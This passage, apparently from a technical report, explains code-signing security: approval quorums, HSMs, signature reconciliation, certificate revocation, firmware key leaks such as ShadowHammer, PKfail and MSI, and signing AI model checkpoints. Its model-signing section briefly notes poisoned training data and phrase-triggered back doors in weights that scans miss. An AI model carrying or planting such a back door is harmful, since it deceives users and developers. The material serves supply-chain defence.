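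Quorums have also failed because intruders collected enough keys. The same audit study lists the Ronin Network, which lost $624 million in 2022 after attackers compromised five of its nine validators' keys. If each key had independently had a 0.1 probability of compromise, the chance of losing five or more would have been about 0.0009. One case is weak evidence about probabilities, but the risks are unlikely to be independent when people store and manage keys in similar ways. The Harmony bridge lost $100 million the same year after attackers obtained the keys of two of its five signers. Under the same assumption, the chance of losing at least two of five keys would have been 0.081, only slightly below the 0.1 for a single key.

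### Do approvals become routine?

Approvals slow down releases, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) reports that many users of crypto wallets click through signing prompts as if they were routine confirmations. Release managers are not ordinary wallet users, but they are probably not immune to this habit. If five approvers each independently approve a false request with probability 0.5, a rule that requires three approvals lets it pass half the time.

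The usual answer to concerns about staff time is that few signatures need approval. Suppose a company signs 2,000 test builds and three public releases a day. If it signs the test builds with a separate key that customers' computers do not trust, only the three releases need people's approval. If three approvers each spend ten minutes on every release, this takes 90 minutes of staff time a day. That cost is noticeable but small compared with that of a recall.

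Human approval can protect software releases if the approvers have something to examine, such as the result of an independent rebuild and a list of source code changes. It doesn't work for identity services like the one whose tokens Storm-0558 forged. These services sign a token whenever somebody logs in, and no person can approve each one, so their owners have to rely on narrowly scoped keys, attestation and automatic rules.

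Even such a service can require approvals for changes to its rules, such as raising a limit, loading new code or giving another account permission to sign. These changes are rare, and one of them was the decisive step at Resolv. Stopping the system should need fewer approvals than changing it, so that it can be stopped faster than it was at Resolv.

### Controls against positions

Each column of the table covers a remote intruder who holds only the position named at the top. "Stops" means the control prevents false signatures, except in the cases listed in the last column.

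| Control | Requester | Signing service | Host with the HSM login | HSM administrator's account | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline key and ceremonies | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | A file that someone doctored before the ceremony |
| Separate keys | Limits to that machine's keys | Limits only if each key has its own service | Limits only if each key has its own login and host | Limits only if each key has its own administrator | Malware signed with a permitted key |
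| Attestation of the caller | Stops stolen credentials and unapproved software | Stops a replaced program | Stops use of the PIN from elsewhere | No effect if the account can turn off the check | Flaws in approved software, and doctored input |
| Rate limits and time windows in the service | Limits the number | No effect | No effect | No effect | A single false signature |
| Quorum approval in the service | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | Requests that a shared display misrepresents |
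| Approval rule inside the HSM | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect if the account can load code | Requests that enough approvers wrongly accept |
| Independent rebuild, compared by the service | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | Back doors in the source code or shared tools |
| Threshold signatures | No effect unless the signers check requests | No effect unless the signers check requests | Stops, if the intruder holds too few shares | Stops, if the intruder holds too few shares | A false request that every signer accepts |

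## How are false signatures found and withdrawn, and why is firmware the hardest case?

Some false signatures get past every control in the table above. To find them, an owner needs a record that the intruder could not edit. Every computer that checks signatures then needs an update so that it rejects them. Ordinary computers can download that update, but some devices check their firmware against a key that nobody can replace.

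### Where to keep the record

A signing service usually keeps a log on its own host that records the requester's name, the file name, the digest and the time. This is the most informative record because only the service can identify the requester. An intruder on build-17 cannot alter the log, but one who controls the service can falsify or omit new entries. An intruder who controls the host can also delete old entries, as may have happened at DigiNotar.

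Copying each entry to a separate server as soon as the service writes it protects the entries already sent. The service can also chain the entries together. If r_i is the i-th record, the service stores with it

e_i = H(e_{i−1} ‖ r_i),

so that removing record 200 changes every later value. An intruder on the host can simply recompute the chain, though. The change shows up only if somebody elsewhere has kept a recent value to compare.

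Some HSMs keep their own log of every use of the key, so an intruder who steals the PIN and bypasses the signing service still leaves a trace. An intruder on the host cannot edit the module's memory, but may be able to send so many requests that new entries overwrite old ones. If the host collects the log, the intruder can alter it in transit unless the module signs it. Someone with an administrator's account may be able to clear the log or turn it off. The entries also lack the requester's name, which the module never receives.

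A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures or certificates, usually run by an outside organisation. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. Proving that an entry is among a million others takes 20 digests, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the current log still contains everything the old one did. An intruder who controls all of a company's machines therefore cannot remove an entry without outsiders being able to detect it.

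However, the intruder can keep a false signature out of the log. To prevent this, the computers that check signatures must reject any signature without proof of logging. Chrome and Safari apply such a rule to website certificates, but Windows and macOS do not for installers. Somebody at the company also has to read the log, because outsiders do not know which releases the company intended.

### 412 signatures and 409 releases

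Reconciliation means comparing the signatures a key has made with the releases the company approved. Suppose that the HSM's log for one month shows 412 signatures with the installer key, and the release managers approved 409 files. Then

412 − 409 = 3

signatures need an explanation. The signing service may have repeated a request after a network fault, in which case the same digest appears twice. An engineer may have tested the key after maintenance. If neither explanation fits, the company may have found an intruder.

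Matching the digests one by one is safer than comparing totals. If one approved file never reached the HSM, only 408 signatures match and four need investigating. If an intruder replaces a genuine installer with a doctored one, the totals stay equal, but the log contains a digest that nobody approved. A module that keeps only a running count cannot reveal the replacement.

A script can run the comparison every night. It would expose the malware that sends one extra request a minute after one day, because 1,440 unexplained signatures would appear. DigiNotar discovered its rogue certificates through a similar comparison, once staff had repaired the test. The list of approved releases must come from a system the intruder does not control, since otherwise the intruder can add the three missing releases to it.

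Reconciliation misses a bad file that the company signs as part of a genuine release. If an intruder alters the build of version 4.2, build-17 produces a doctored installer, the release manager approves version 4.2, and the HSM signs the installer. The installer's digest is in both lists, so the comparison still leaves the same three signatures to investigate.

In 2019, the security company Kaspersky found what may be real examples in signed video games from Asian companies, including *PointBlank* by the South Korean firm Zepetto. The malicious code had been compiled into the programs, and Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had either accessed the source code or broken into the systems where the companies compiled it. If the companies then approved those files as ordinary releases, comparing lists would not have exposed them. An independent rebuild could have caught tampering during compilation,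 but not a change to the source code.

### Revoking a certificate

Nobody can erase a signature that an intruder already holds, so the company usually asks the certification authority to revoke its certificate. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to its revocation list, which other computers download, and may also answer online queries about individual certificates.

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certification authorities and software makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) require an authority to revoke a code-signing certificate within 24 hours if the publisher asks in writing, if there is evidence that someone has compromised the key, or if the authority is reasonably sure that someone used the certificate to sign suspect code. The authority must issue a new list of revoked certificates at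 least every seven days, and each list may remain current for up to ten days. A computer that relies on a saved list may therefore keep accepting a revoked certificate for days.

Revocation applies to the certificate, not to individual files. If a company has signed 1,200 genuine files and one false one with the same key, a plain revocation invalidates all 1,201. According to Apple's *Developer ID*, a Mac app no longer launches once Apple has revoked its certificate, even if the app is already installed. Customers could therefore lose working programs because of one falsely signed file that they never received.

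The Forum's rules let a certificate authority delay revocation if a maker of signature-checking software, such as Microsoft, requests the delay because immediate revocation could do widespread harm. The delay also gives an intruder who has copied the key more time to use it.

### Timestamps and cut-off dates

When a company withdraws false signatures, it can keep most of its genuine files valid if it can prove when it signed them. After signing, it sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs the result. The company can't rely on its own clock, because an intruder on the host can set it back.

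The certification authority can then give the revocation a cut-off date in the past. If t is the time in the timestamp and D the cut-off, a verifier accepts the file only if

t < D.

Setting D too late leaves false signatures with earlier timestamps valid, but setting it earlier invalidates more genuine files. Suppose the company signs three installers a day and its logs show an intruder from 3 to 15 March. If it sets D to 3 March, about 12 × 3 = 36 genuine files stop verifying, and the company has to sign them again. If the logs are missing and the company moves D back another 60 days to be safe, the number rises to 72 × 3 = 216. The Forum recommends the earliest date of suspected compromise, and Adobe likewise set its date before the first known false signature.

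Timestamps also let a signature stay valid after its certificate expires. Without them, a program signed in 2024 might fail to install in 2030 only because the certificate had expired. But an intruder can get a timestamp for a false signature, since the timestamp authority receives only a digest. The false signature then stays valid after the certificate expires, so somebody has to find it and have the certificate revoked.

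### A second check during the grace period

Publishers often want a grace period before revocation so that customers can install newly signed versions. An intruder who has a copy of the old key can also use that time to sign malware. A platform can reduce this danger by requiring something besides the publisher's signature.

Apple's notarization is such a requirement. A developer sends a finished program to Apple, which scans it for malware and issues a "ticket" for that version. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, programs from outside its App Store have needed both a developer's signature and notarization since macOS 10.15 to run under the default settings. The two checks work independently, so the company and Apple can withdraw an old certificate in stages:

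1. Apple stops notarizing new programs signed with the old certificate.
2. The company signs its current products with a new certificate, and customers update.
3. Apple revokes the old certificate.

Between the first stage and the last, genuine programs keep their tickets and continue to run. Malware that an intruder signs with the old key has no ticket, so macOS blocks it unless the user overrides the warning. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes such a withdrawal, with revocation planned for 28 days after the announcement.

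Blocking new tickets does not affect malware that Apple notarized earlier. Apple's *Notarizing macOS Software Before Distribution* describes a record of the software notarized under each signing key. A developer can find the malware by reconciling this record with its approved releases, and an intruder in the developer's network cannot edit Apple's copy. Apple can then revoke the tickets for only the unauthorised versions.

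A company that kept its key in an HSM can also make a grace period safe by shutting down its signing service, as Adobe did.

### ShadowHammer, 2019

An attack on the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS shows how hard it can be to withdraw a certificate that has signed many genuine files. In January 2019 Kaspersky discovered altered copies of ASUS Live Update, the program that updates the company's computers. The attackers had taken a genuine ASUS file from 2015, added a program that downloads further malware, and signed the result with ASUS certificates. Customers received these altered files from ASUS's official domain.

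The altered files reached more than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's products. The malware compared the hardware address of each network adapter with a built-in list and contacted the attackers' server only if it found a match, so on most computers it did nothing further. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples. It attributes the long delay in discovery partly to the valid signatures. A Reddit user had posted a picture of a strange ASUS update message in June 2018, seven months before Kaspersky found the malware.

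The attackers used two certificates that ASUS had also used to sign at least 3,000 genuine files. Kaspersky therefore considered the certificates very hard to revoke, but thought revocation necessary. None of the malicious files had a timestamp, so revoking the certificates from a set date would have invalidated every malicious file but no genuine file timestamped before that date. A month after Kaspersky's report, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the two certificates. It had added further checks to version 3.6.8 of Live Update, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019).

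An HSM might have helped, depending on how the attackers got their signatures. Kaspersky thought the attackers had either copied the certificates with their keys or taken over an ASUS machine where these were installed. An HSM would have stopped them from copying the keys, but attackers on a permitted machine could have sent their files to the HSM for signing.

Hardware does seem to have hindered the attackers. ASUS also had an "extended validation" (EV) certificate, which requires stricter identity checks and a key kept in hardware. The attackers never used it in the samples Kaspersky found, and Kaspersky believes they had no access to the signing device. This is an inference from the absence of such files, but it is consistent with the case of DigiNotar's CCV key.

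### The hardware rule of June 2023

The CA/Browser Forum has since extended the hardware requirement to ordinary code-signing certificates. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains that publishers without an EV certificate could previously generate their keys in software, which made them easy to copy. Those publishers had to promise to keep the key in hardware, but an uncertified USB token was acceptable.

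Since 1 June 2023, a publisher must generate, store and use its signing key in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or to EAL 4+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The publisher may run its own module, rent one in the cloud or use an outside signing service. An outside service must meet the stricter Level 3. Certification authorities must verify compliance, for example through an audit or a statement, signed by the module, that it created the key and cannot export it.

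The key-protection rules no longer allow publishers to keep a key in a file on a build server, which removes the easiest way to steal one. This does little to prevent misuse of keys. A signing service must authenticate the people or servers that request signatures, but Adobe's build server would have passed that check. The key-protection rules do not require anyone to examine a file before the hardware signs it. They require logging of all operations on keys in the cloud, but not when a publisher uses its own module.

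The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which Microsoft proposed, also cut the maximum life of certificates from 39 months to 460 days for those issued from 1 March 2026. Seven certification authorities voted for it, two abstained and none opposed it. The June 2026 version of the rules keeps that limit.

Certificates issued under the earlier rules keep their original expiry dates. Those issued before the hardware requirement had all expired by the end of August 2026, 39 months after the requirement began. A certificate issued on the last day of February 2026 can remain valid until late May 2029.

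A shorter certificate life helps an owner who never notices a theft. A thief who copies the key on the day the authority issues the certificate now has less than half of the previous 39 months (about 1,187 days) to use it. The benefit is smaller if the publisher has the same key certified again, because the stolen copy then works with the new certificate too. In either case, signatures on malware timestamped before the certificate expires remain valid afterward.

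These rules cover only certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Device makers often create their own firmware keys and build the matching public keys into their products, so the hardware rule does not apply to their signing keys.

### Why a device cannot forget a fused key

Firmware is software stored in a device's chips that starts before the operating system. When a computer checks its firmware at power-on, it has no network connection yet, so it cannot download a revocation list, and its clock may be wrong, so it cannot rely on the date. It has to decide whether to trust the firmware using only what is already stored in the device.

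Intel's Boot Guard, a feature of many PC processors and chipsets, performs this check. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by a firmware security company, describes the data involved. The check works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer's root public key is stored with the firmware, and its digest is in the chipset's fuses. The computer hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses.
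2. It uses that key to verify a short file, the Key Manifest, which contains the digest of another public key.
3. It uses the other key to verify the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the digest of the first block of firmware.
4. It hashes that block and compares the digests, and the manufacturer's policy determines what happens if they differ.

A fuse is a tiny element in a chip that the manufacturer can change once and never change back, so an attacker cannot replace a key digest stored in fuses with that of another key. But the manufacturer cannot replace it either if the private key leaks, and anyone with the leaked key can then sign firmware that passes the check for as long as the device is in use.

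Verifiers might accept a stolen key for a year after the break-in if it has an ordinary certificate, but devices with a fused key accept it until they are scrapped. Keeping the key in an HSM matters more for firmware, because a thief with a copy could sign new firmware for perhaps ten years. However, signatures that an intruder obtains by misusing the HSM last just as long, and shutting out the intruder does not invalidate them.

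Manufacturers can prepare to replace a signing key, because some chips have fuses for several key digests and another set that permanently retires a digest. The manufacturer can then move to a spare key if it kept the spare's private half somewhere else. The number of spares is fixed when the chip is made, and each device has to run the update that retires the old key.

### Anti-rollback counters

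A device can also reject old firmware without replacing its key. Each firmware image carries a security version number v inside the signed part, and the device keeps a minimum N in fuses. It runs the image only if

v ≥ N.

Suppose an intruder gets a doctored image signed with v = 5. The manufacturer releases a clean image with v = 6, and each device that installs it raises N to 6. The doctored image no longer starts on those devices, although its signature is still mathematically correct. Genuine images with v = 5 no longer start either, so the owner cannot return to the old version if the new one has a fault. A simple counter made of 32 fuses can rise only 32 times, which discourages manufacturers from raising it for every minor repair.

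The counter is designed to block genuine old firmware with known flaws. An intruder who can request signatures may be able to get around it, because whoever prepares the image chooses its version number. If the intruder requests a signature on an image with v = 32, the highest value, no later increase in the counter will exclude it. A device that installs this image may also raise N to 32 and then refuse every genuine update with a lower number.

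To prevent this, the signing service has to read the version number from the full image and refuse to sign any number the company has not reached. A service that receives only a digest cannot make this check. Running the check inside an HSM would also restrict an intruder who controls the service. Neither check helps once a thief has a copy of the key, because the thief can sign any version number at any time.

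### PKfail, 2024

In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models used test keys never meant for customers as their Platform Key, the master key for Secure Boot. Secure Boot checks the programs that start between the firmware and the operating system, and the Platform Key authorises changes to its lists of permitted and forbidden software. Anyone who has the private half of a test key and access to a computer that relies on it can add malware to the permitted list.

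Binarly's *PKfail* traces the keys to companies that write basic firmware for many manufacturers, chiefly American Megatrends International (AMI). AMI included a test key in its sample firmware and expected each manufacturer to replace it. The test keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP", but many manufacturers shipped them. Binarly found 22 such keys, affecting almost 900 device models, in firmware released from May 2012 to June 2024. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection used one of these keys. The problem had been known since 2016, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay*, a summary of a conference talk by the researchers.

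A suspected employee of a company that builds devices for other brands published the private half of one key in an open GitHub repository, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an account that dates Binarly's discovery of this leak to January 2023, but Binarly's own announcement dates it to 2024.

Binarly also offered a free scanner. Pagani (2024) reported in *PKfail Two Months Later* that users had submitted 10,095 firmware images, of which 791 (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. The post gives 8.5%, which is the ratio of affected images to safe ones. The most common key, found in 230 images, was the one from GitHub. The affected equipment included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. Users chose which images to submit, so the percentage may not hold for all computers in use.

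This failure is easier to repair than a leaked Boot Guard key, because the Platform Key is in rewritable memory. A manufacturer can replace the key with a firmware update, and Pagani reports that Protectli did so promptly. Dell's firmware for some product lines already replaced AMI's test values with Dell's own. Every other affected computer remains exposed until its owner installs an update.

Binarly recommends that manufacturers create their own Platform Keys and manage them with HSMs. An HSM would have kept the private key out of the repository, but it would not have prevented the main mistake, which was shipping computers with AMI's test key. A computer accepts whichever public key is in its memory, so someone has to compare that key with the one in the HSM before the computer leaves the factory.

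### The MSI leak, 2023

The keys that leaked from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, are harder to replace. After a cyberattack in March 2023, the attackers published the company's source code, along with private keys. Binarly's analysis lists keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. The first reports, such as Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, put the number of products with leaked Boot Guard keys at 116.

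The leak included private keys for both manifests that Boot Guard checks, so an attacker could sign altered firmware that the affected products would accept. Binarly warned that withdrawing such keys can take years or be impossible by design. It also examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code there during the breach, but a thief can still sign firmware and deliver it another way.

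Binarly and Intel disagreed about how far the damage extends. Intel told BleepingComputer that computer manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these are not Intel's signing keys. Binarly had found a key from an earlier Lenovo leak in both Intel and Supermicro devices, and suggested that Intel might be generating keys for its customers. It found another key, which unlocks debugging functions, in leaked source code from both MSI and ASUS. Binarly acknowledged that this key might be left over from development and that finished products should reject it.

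An HSM would probably have helped more at MSI than in the other two cases. The keys were in files that the attackers could copy along with the source code. They could not have copied keys created inside a module and marked "unextractable". Companies that shared a key would each have had to give up their copy or send their signing requests to whichever company held the HSM.

Even if MSI's keys had been in an HSM, the attackers were inside its network and might have found a machine that was allowed to request signatures. Any firmware they got signed could have remained valid for the life of the products, unless MSI could exclude it with a version counter. But they would have had to prepare each image before MSI shut them out, and they could not have published the key for others to use.

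## How is a model checkpoint signed, and what does the hardware see?

AI developers distribute many of their models as files, and anyone who can alter those files can change how the model behaves. A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Developers usually split a large checkpoint into many files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommended pieces of about 20 GB and rejected files above 50 GB. The weights normally come with configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes.

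Google (2025) describes how one team or company often trains a large general model, another adjusts it for a particular task, and a third builds it into an application. They pass the files along through model hubs, which are sites or internal stores for sharing models. A signature lets each recipient check that the files are the ones the previous party signed.

### One signature for many files

Signing every file separately would let someone combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and each signature would still verify. Signing one large archive would force recipients to download and hash all of it, even if they needed only part.

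The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format in June 2025 that avoids both problems. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers a list of all the files. The signing tool works as follows:

1. It hashes each file and writes the file's path and digest into a list, the manifest.
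2. It puts the manifest into a "statement", a standard form for claims about files.
3. It signs the statement and stores both together in an "envelope".
4. It adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a small separate file next to the model.

The recipient's tool checks the signature, hashes the model's files again and compares the digests with those in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a small language model and then deleting its configuration file, which made the check fail.

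Changing any file still requires a new signature on the manifest, but the signer only has to rehash that file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that a tool can hash files in parallel and split very large files into parts. The tool can also reduce the manifest to one root digest, which other records can use to refer to the whole model.

### From 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes

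Consider a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in two bytes:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

If the developer splits the checkpoint into 30 equal files, each is about 4.7 GB. SHA-256 gives a 32-byte digest for each file, so the manifest contains

30 × 32 = 960 bytes

of digests. File names and formatting bring it to a few kilobytes. Leaving aside the wrapping around the manifest, the tool then computes

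h = H(manifest),

which is another 32 bytes, and the signing key processes only h. A program can also give an HSM the data instead of the digest, in which case the module receives the few kilobytes of names and digests and computes h itself. In neither case does it receive any of the weights.

If an intruder changes one weight, which is two bytes in file 17, the digest of file 17 changes, and so does h. If the developer has already signed the checkpoint, the recipient's check fails. If the intruder makes the change before signing, the tool hashes the altered file, the HSM signs the new h, and the check succeeds. The same happens if the intruder substitutes a different model.

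A poisoned checkpoint is even harder to detect. The attacker has tampered with the training, for instance by adding harmful examples to the data, so the training run itself produced the bad weights. Signing at a different time would not help, because there was never a clean file to protect. Google therefore makes its assurance to users conditional on the training infrastructure being trustworthy and uncompromised.

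### What could a service check if it had the weights?

A signing service that receives an installer can scan it. It could receive a checkpoint too, since 140 GB takes

140 × 8 / 10 = 112 seconds

over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. The difficulty is knowing what to look for. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the model, and a scanner can search for that. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, recommends both scanning and signing, because a signature doesn't show that the signed content is safe. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner and helped develop the signing format, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. However, neither measure would reliably find a back door in the weights themselves, such as one that responds only to a particular phrase.

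Rebuilding an installer independently can reveal that someone altered it during the build, but the same check is rarely practical for a trained model. A second 60-day training run would cost as much as the first and would probably not produce identical weights, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

Developers can more easily repeat the steps after training. Many publish a smaller version in which each weight takes one byte instead of two, which shrinks a 140 GB model to 70 GB. If this conversion always gives the same result, a second machine can convert the same signed checkpoint and compare digests. This would reveal tampering during the conversion, but not earlier tampering.

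### Where the signing key is kept

The format works with several kinds of key. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its preview version of the signing tool, covers the four options below. Sigstore is a set of signing services that replaces long-lived keys with short-lived ones. The next section explains how it issues certificates.

| Option | Where the private key is | What a recipient must already know or trust | What an intruder on the signing machine can get |
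|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | A file | The public key | A copy of the key |
| Certificate | Usually a file | The authority that issued the certificate | A copy of the key |
| HSM through PKCS#11 | Inside the module | The public key or the issuing authority | Signatures, while access lasts |
| Sigstore | On the signing machine, for a short time | Sigstore's services and the signer's expected identity | Signatures in the machine's name, while access lasts |

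A certificate changes how recipients recognise the key but doesn't make the key harder to copy. A developer can also keep the key in an HSM, which makes copying harder.

Red Hat's tool finds the HSM's key through an address that the user supplies. The address can include the HSM's PIN or point to a file that contains it. If a developer runs the tool this way on a training machine, that machine requests the signature, acts as the signing service and holds the HSM login, so an intruder there faces no separate check. It is safer to have the training machine send the manifest to a separate signing service that holds the PIN.

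With Sigstore, the developer has no long-lived key to put in an HSM. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default and explains that each certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. An intruder who copies a key after its certificate has expired gains little, but one who controls the training job can request a new certificate in the job's name.

Sigstore records each signature in a transparency log, which its announcement presents as a safeguard against a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name. Red Hat advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected signatures. Recipients must also specify whose signature they expect, since anyone with a suitable account can sign a model under their own name.

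A public log may be unsuitable for unreleased models because hourly entries from one training pipeline could show competitors when a run began and ended. Red Hat's tool also works with a private Sigstore installation, but outsiders cannot inspect its log, so an intruder who controls the installation may be able to hide entries.

### 1,440 checkpoints and a few releases

Long training runs save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 60-day run that saves every hour produces

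60 × 24 = 1,440 checkpoints.

If three people each spent ten minutes approving every one, they would need

1,440 × 30 minutes = 720 hours,

and they would have to work through the night. The approvers would also have little to examine in a half-trained model. These signatures therefore have to be automatic. Sigstore suggests building signing into the command that saves a model, so that developers need not change their training code.

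Automatic signatures are useful when the run restarts after a failure. If the training job verifies a checkpoint before loading it, an intruder with access only to the storage server cannot get it to load altered weights. But the intruder could replace the day 40 checkpoint with the genuine one from day 20, and its signature would still verify. To prevent this, the developer can include the step number in the file names, which the manifest covers, and have the job refuse any checkpoint with the wrong number.

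An intruder on the training machine can still get a doctored checkpoint signed. A limit of one signature per hour would stop extra requests, but the intruder could replace the genuine checkpoint with the doctored one.

A developer may publish only a handful of models a year, so people have time to approve each public release. If the same key also signed training checkpoints, it would have to be available at every hour of the run, and people could not approve each signature. An intruder on the training machine could then use the key to sign a model that customers would accept as a release.

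A shared key causes trouble even when every signing request is genuine. All 1,440 checkpoints would carry a signature that customers trust, although the company meant to publish perhaps one of them. If somebody leaked the checkpoint from hour 700, which the company had not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests, it would pass as an official release.

The developer should therefore have two keys:

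- An internal key signs checkpoints automatically, and only the company's own training and evaluation machines accept it.
- A release key signs published models after human approval and stays inactive the rest of the time.

The separation fails if customers' software accepts the internal key, as it failed with Microsoft's consumer key. A developer who uses Sigstore can get the same separation by using one identity for the training pipeline and another for the release pipeline.

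The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again when the company publishes it. An insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication, but the release service can detect a substitution made after the first signing if it verifies the internal signature before adding its own. If the company converted the weights between the two signings, the service also needs a record that connects the new files to the old ones.

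### Tying a release to its evaluation

Without evidence beyond the digest, the people who approve a release are blind signing. The most useful evidence is a record of how the model performed in tests, but it must concern the files that the company is about to publish. A root digest can make that connection:

1. A machine outside the training system loads the candidate model, computes its root digest R_eval from the files it loads, and runs the tests.
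2. It signs a record containing R_eval, the tests and the results, using a key of its own.
3. The release service computes R_release from the files waiting for publication.
4. It continues only if R_release = R_eval and the results meet the company's requirements.
5. The approvers read the record and approve that digest, and the HSM signs with the release key.

If an intruder replaces the model after the tests, R_release changes, the comparison fails, and the release stops. As with an independent rebuild, the comparison is safest when code inside the HSM performs it.

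Step 4 also catches honest mistakes, such as testing the 140 GB version but publishing the 70 GB one. The conversion changes the files, so the digests differ. The company can also test the smaller version, or it can sign a conversion record that gives the digests before and after. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this kind of link signature chaining. A chain shows where the smaller model came from, but not that it still passes the tests.

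The evaluation record can also be wrong. An intruder on the evaluation machine can sign invented scores, and properly run tests can miss a back door whose trigger nobody tried. The Coalition treats each record as a claim by a named party, and recipients decide whether to believe that party. If a claim turns out to be false, they can trust its author less in future, but this doesn't protect the first people to use a bad model.

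Standard tools did not yet support such records when the format appeared. In April 2025 Google announced work on signed evaluation results, and in June Maruseac and colleagues described a section for custom fields that would be supported later. Red Hat mentions signed model cards (structured descriptions of a model) as a future use. A company can still publish its evaluation as a separate signed statement that includes the model's root digest.

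### Who signs models?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so the published signature does not protect against changes made during those steps. The announcement mentions a private signing key but does not state whether an HSM holds it.

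NVIDIA's catalogue includes models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on Llama shows only that NVIDIA published those files. Whether they match what Meta produced depends on how NVIDIA checked its copy.

Soule and Bergmann write in *IBM Granite 4.0* that IBM has begun signing all Granite 4 checkpoints before release, and that each comes with a signature file. IBM's *Granite* page states that, as of 29 April 2026, the company was signing its released language, vision, speech, embedding and guardian models. IBM uses Sigstore, at least for the release that its instructions cover, and users check for a particular IBM email address instead of a long-lived IBM key. Anyone who can log in as that address could sign a model in IBM's name, so securing that account matters more than how any key is stored.

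Red Hat also distributes Granite models as container images (ready-to-run software bundles). It tells customers to verify these images with its product signing key, using a different tool from the one for OpenSSF's format.

Google's model hub, Kaggle, has instead tried signing models itself. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and then displays whether the signature is valid. Model authors need no new tools, but the signature covers the model only from the upload onwards, and someone who has stolen an author's account can upload a doctored model and have it signed. The case study's introduction lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, although the work the study describes was an experiment.

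Signing at upload also doesn't show whether a model matches what its creators intended during training. The format's developers had pointed out three months earlier, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicated this. Only a signature that the training system makes and the hub checks could do so.

According to *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, NVIDIA has begun to use the same format for agent skills. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can use. An approver can read a skill before signing it, so human review is more useful for skills than for weights.

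### Who checks the signatures?

Signing protects recipients from a model altered by a malicious hub only if they verify the signature and get the publisher's key or identity from somewhere the hub doesn't control. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk depends on both conditions. Even then, a malicious hub can offer an old release, whose genuine signature still verifies, unless recipients check the version.

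NVIDIA leaves users to verify model signatures themselves. Its NIM containers, which package a model with the software to run it, automatically compare downloaded files with expected checksums. This detects a damaged download, but not tampering by an attacker who can replace both the files and the checksums. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate procedure for checking the signature, in which the user finds out which model version the container uses, downloads that model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification tool.

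That procedure has two weak points. First, the certificate comes from the same NGC service as the model, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace both. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier, or compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change. Second, the customer verifies a separately downloaded copy of the model, so they still have to check that the container loads the same files.

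Companies that run models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, can automate verification. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that verifies a model before the program using it starts and blocks the program if the check fails. The Coalition likewise recommends checking as close as possible to loading, so that an intruder has less time to replace the files after the check. The announcement describes the add-on as an early version still in development. It checks only programs that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a program without the label can start with an unverified model.

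## What does a pipeline's release attestation prove if the pipeline is compromised?

Some publishers have no long-lived signing key to put in an HSM. They build their software with a pipeline, a series of automated jobs. Each job that signs something makes a new key, uses it for a few minutes and discards it. Recipients then rely on a release attestation, a signed statement of facts about a file, such as which pipeline built it and from which source.

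Users of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can look up such attestations. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) shows one for a small signing library. It contains the source repository's address, the identifier of the commit (a saved state of the source code), the workflow file that controlled the build, the event that started the build and the run number. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, this gives developers a verifiable link to the source code and build instructions, but doesn't guarantee that the package is free of malicious code.

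### Signing without a stored key

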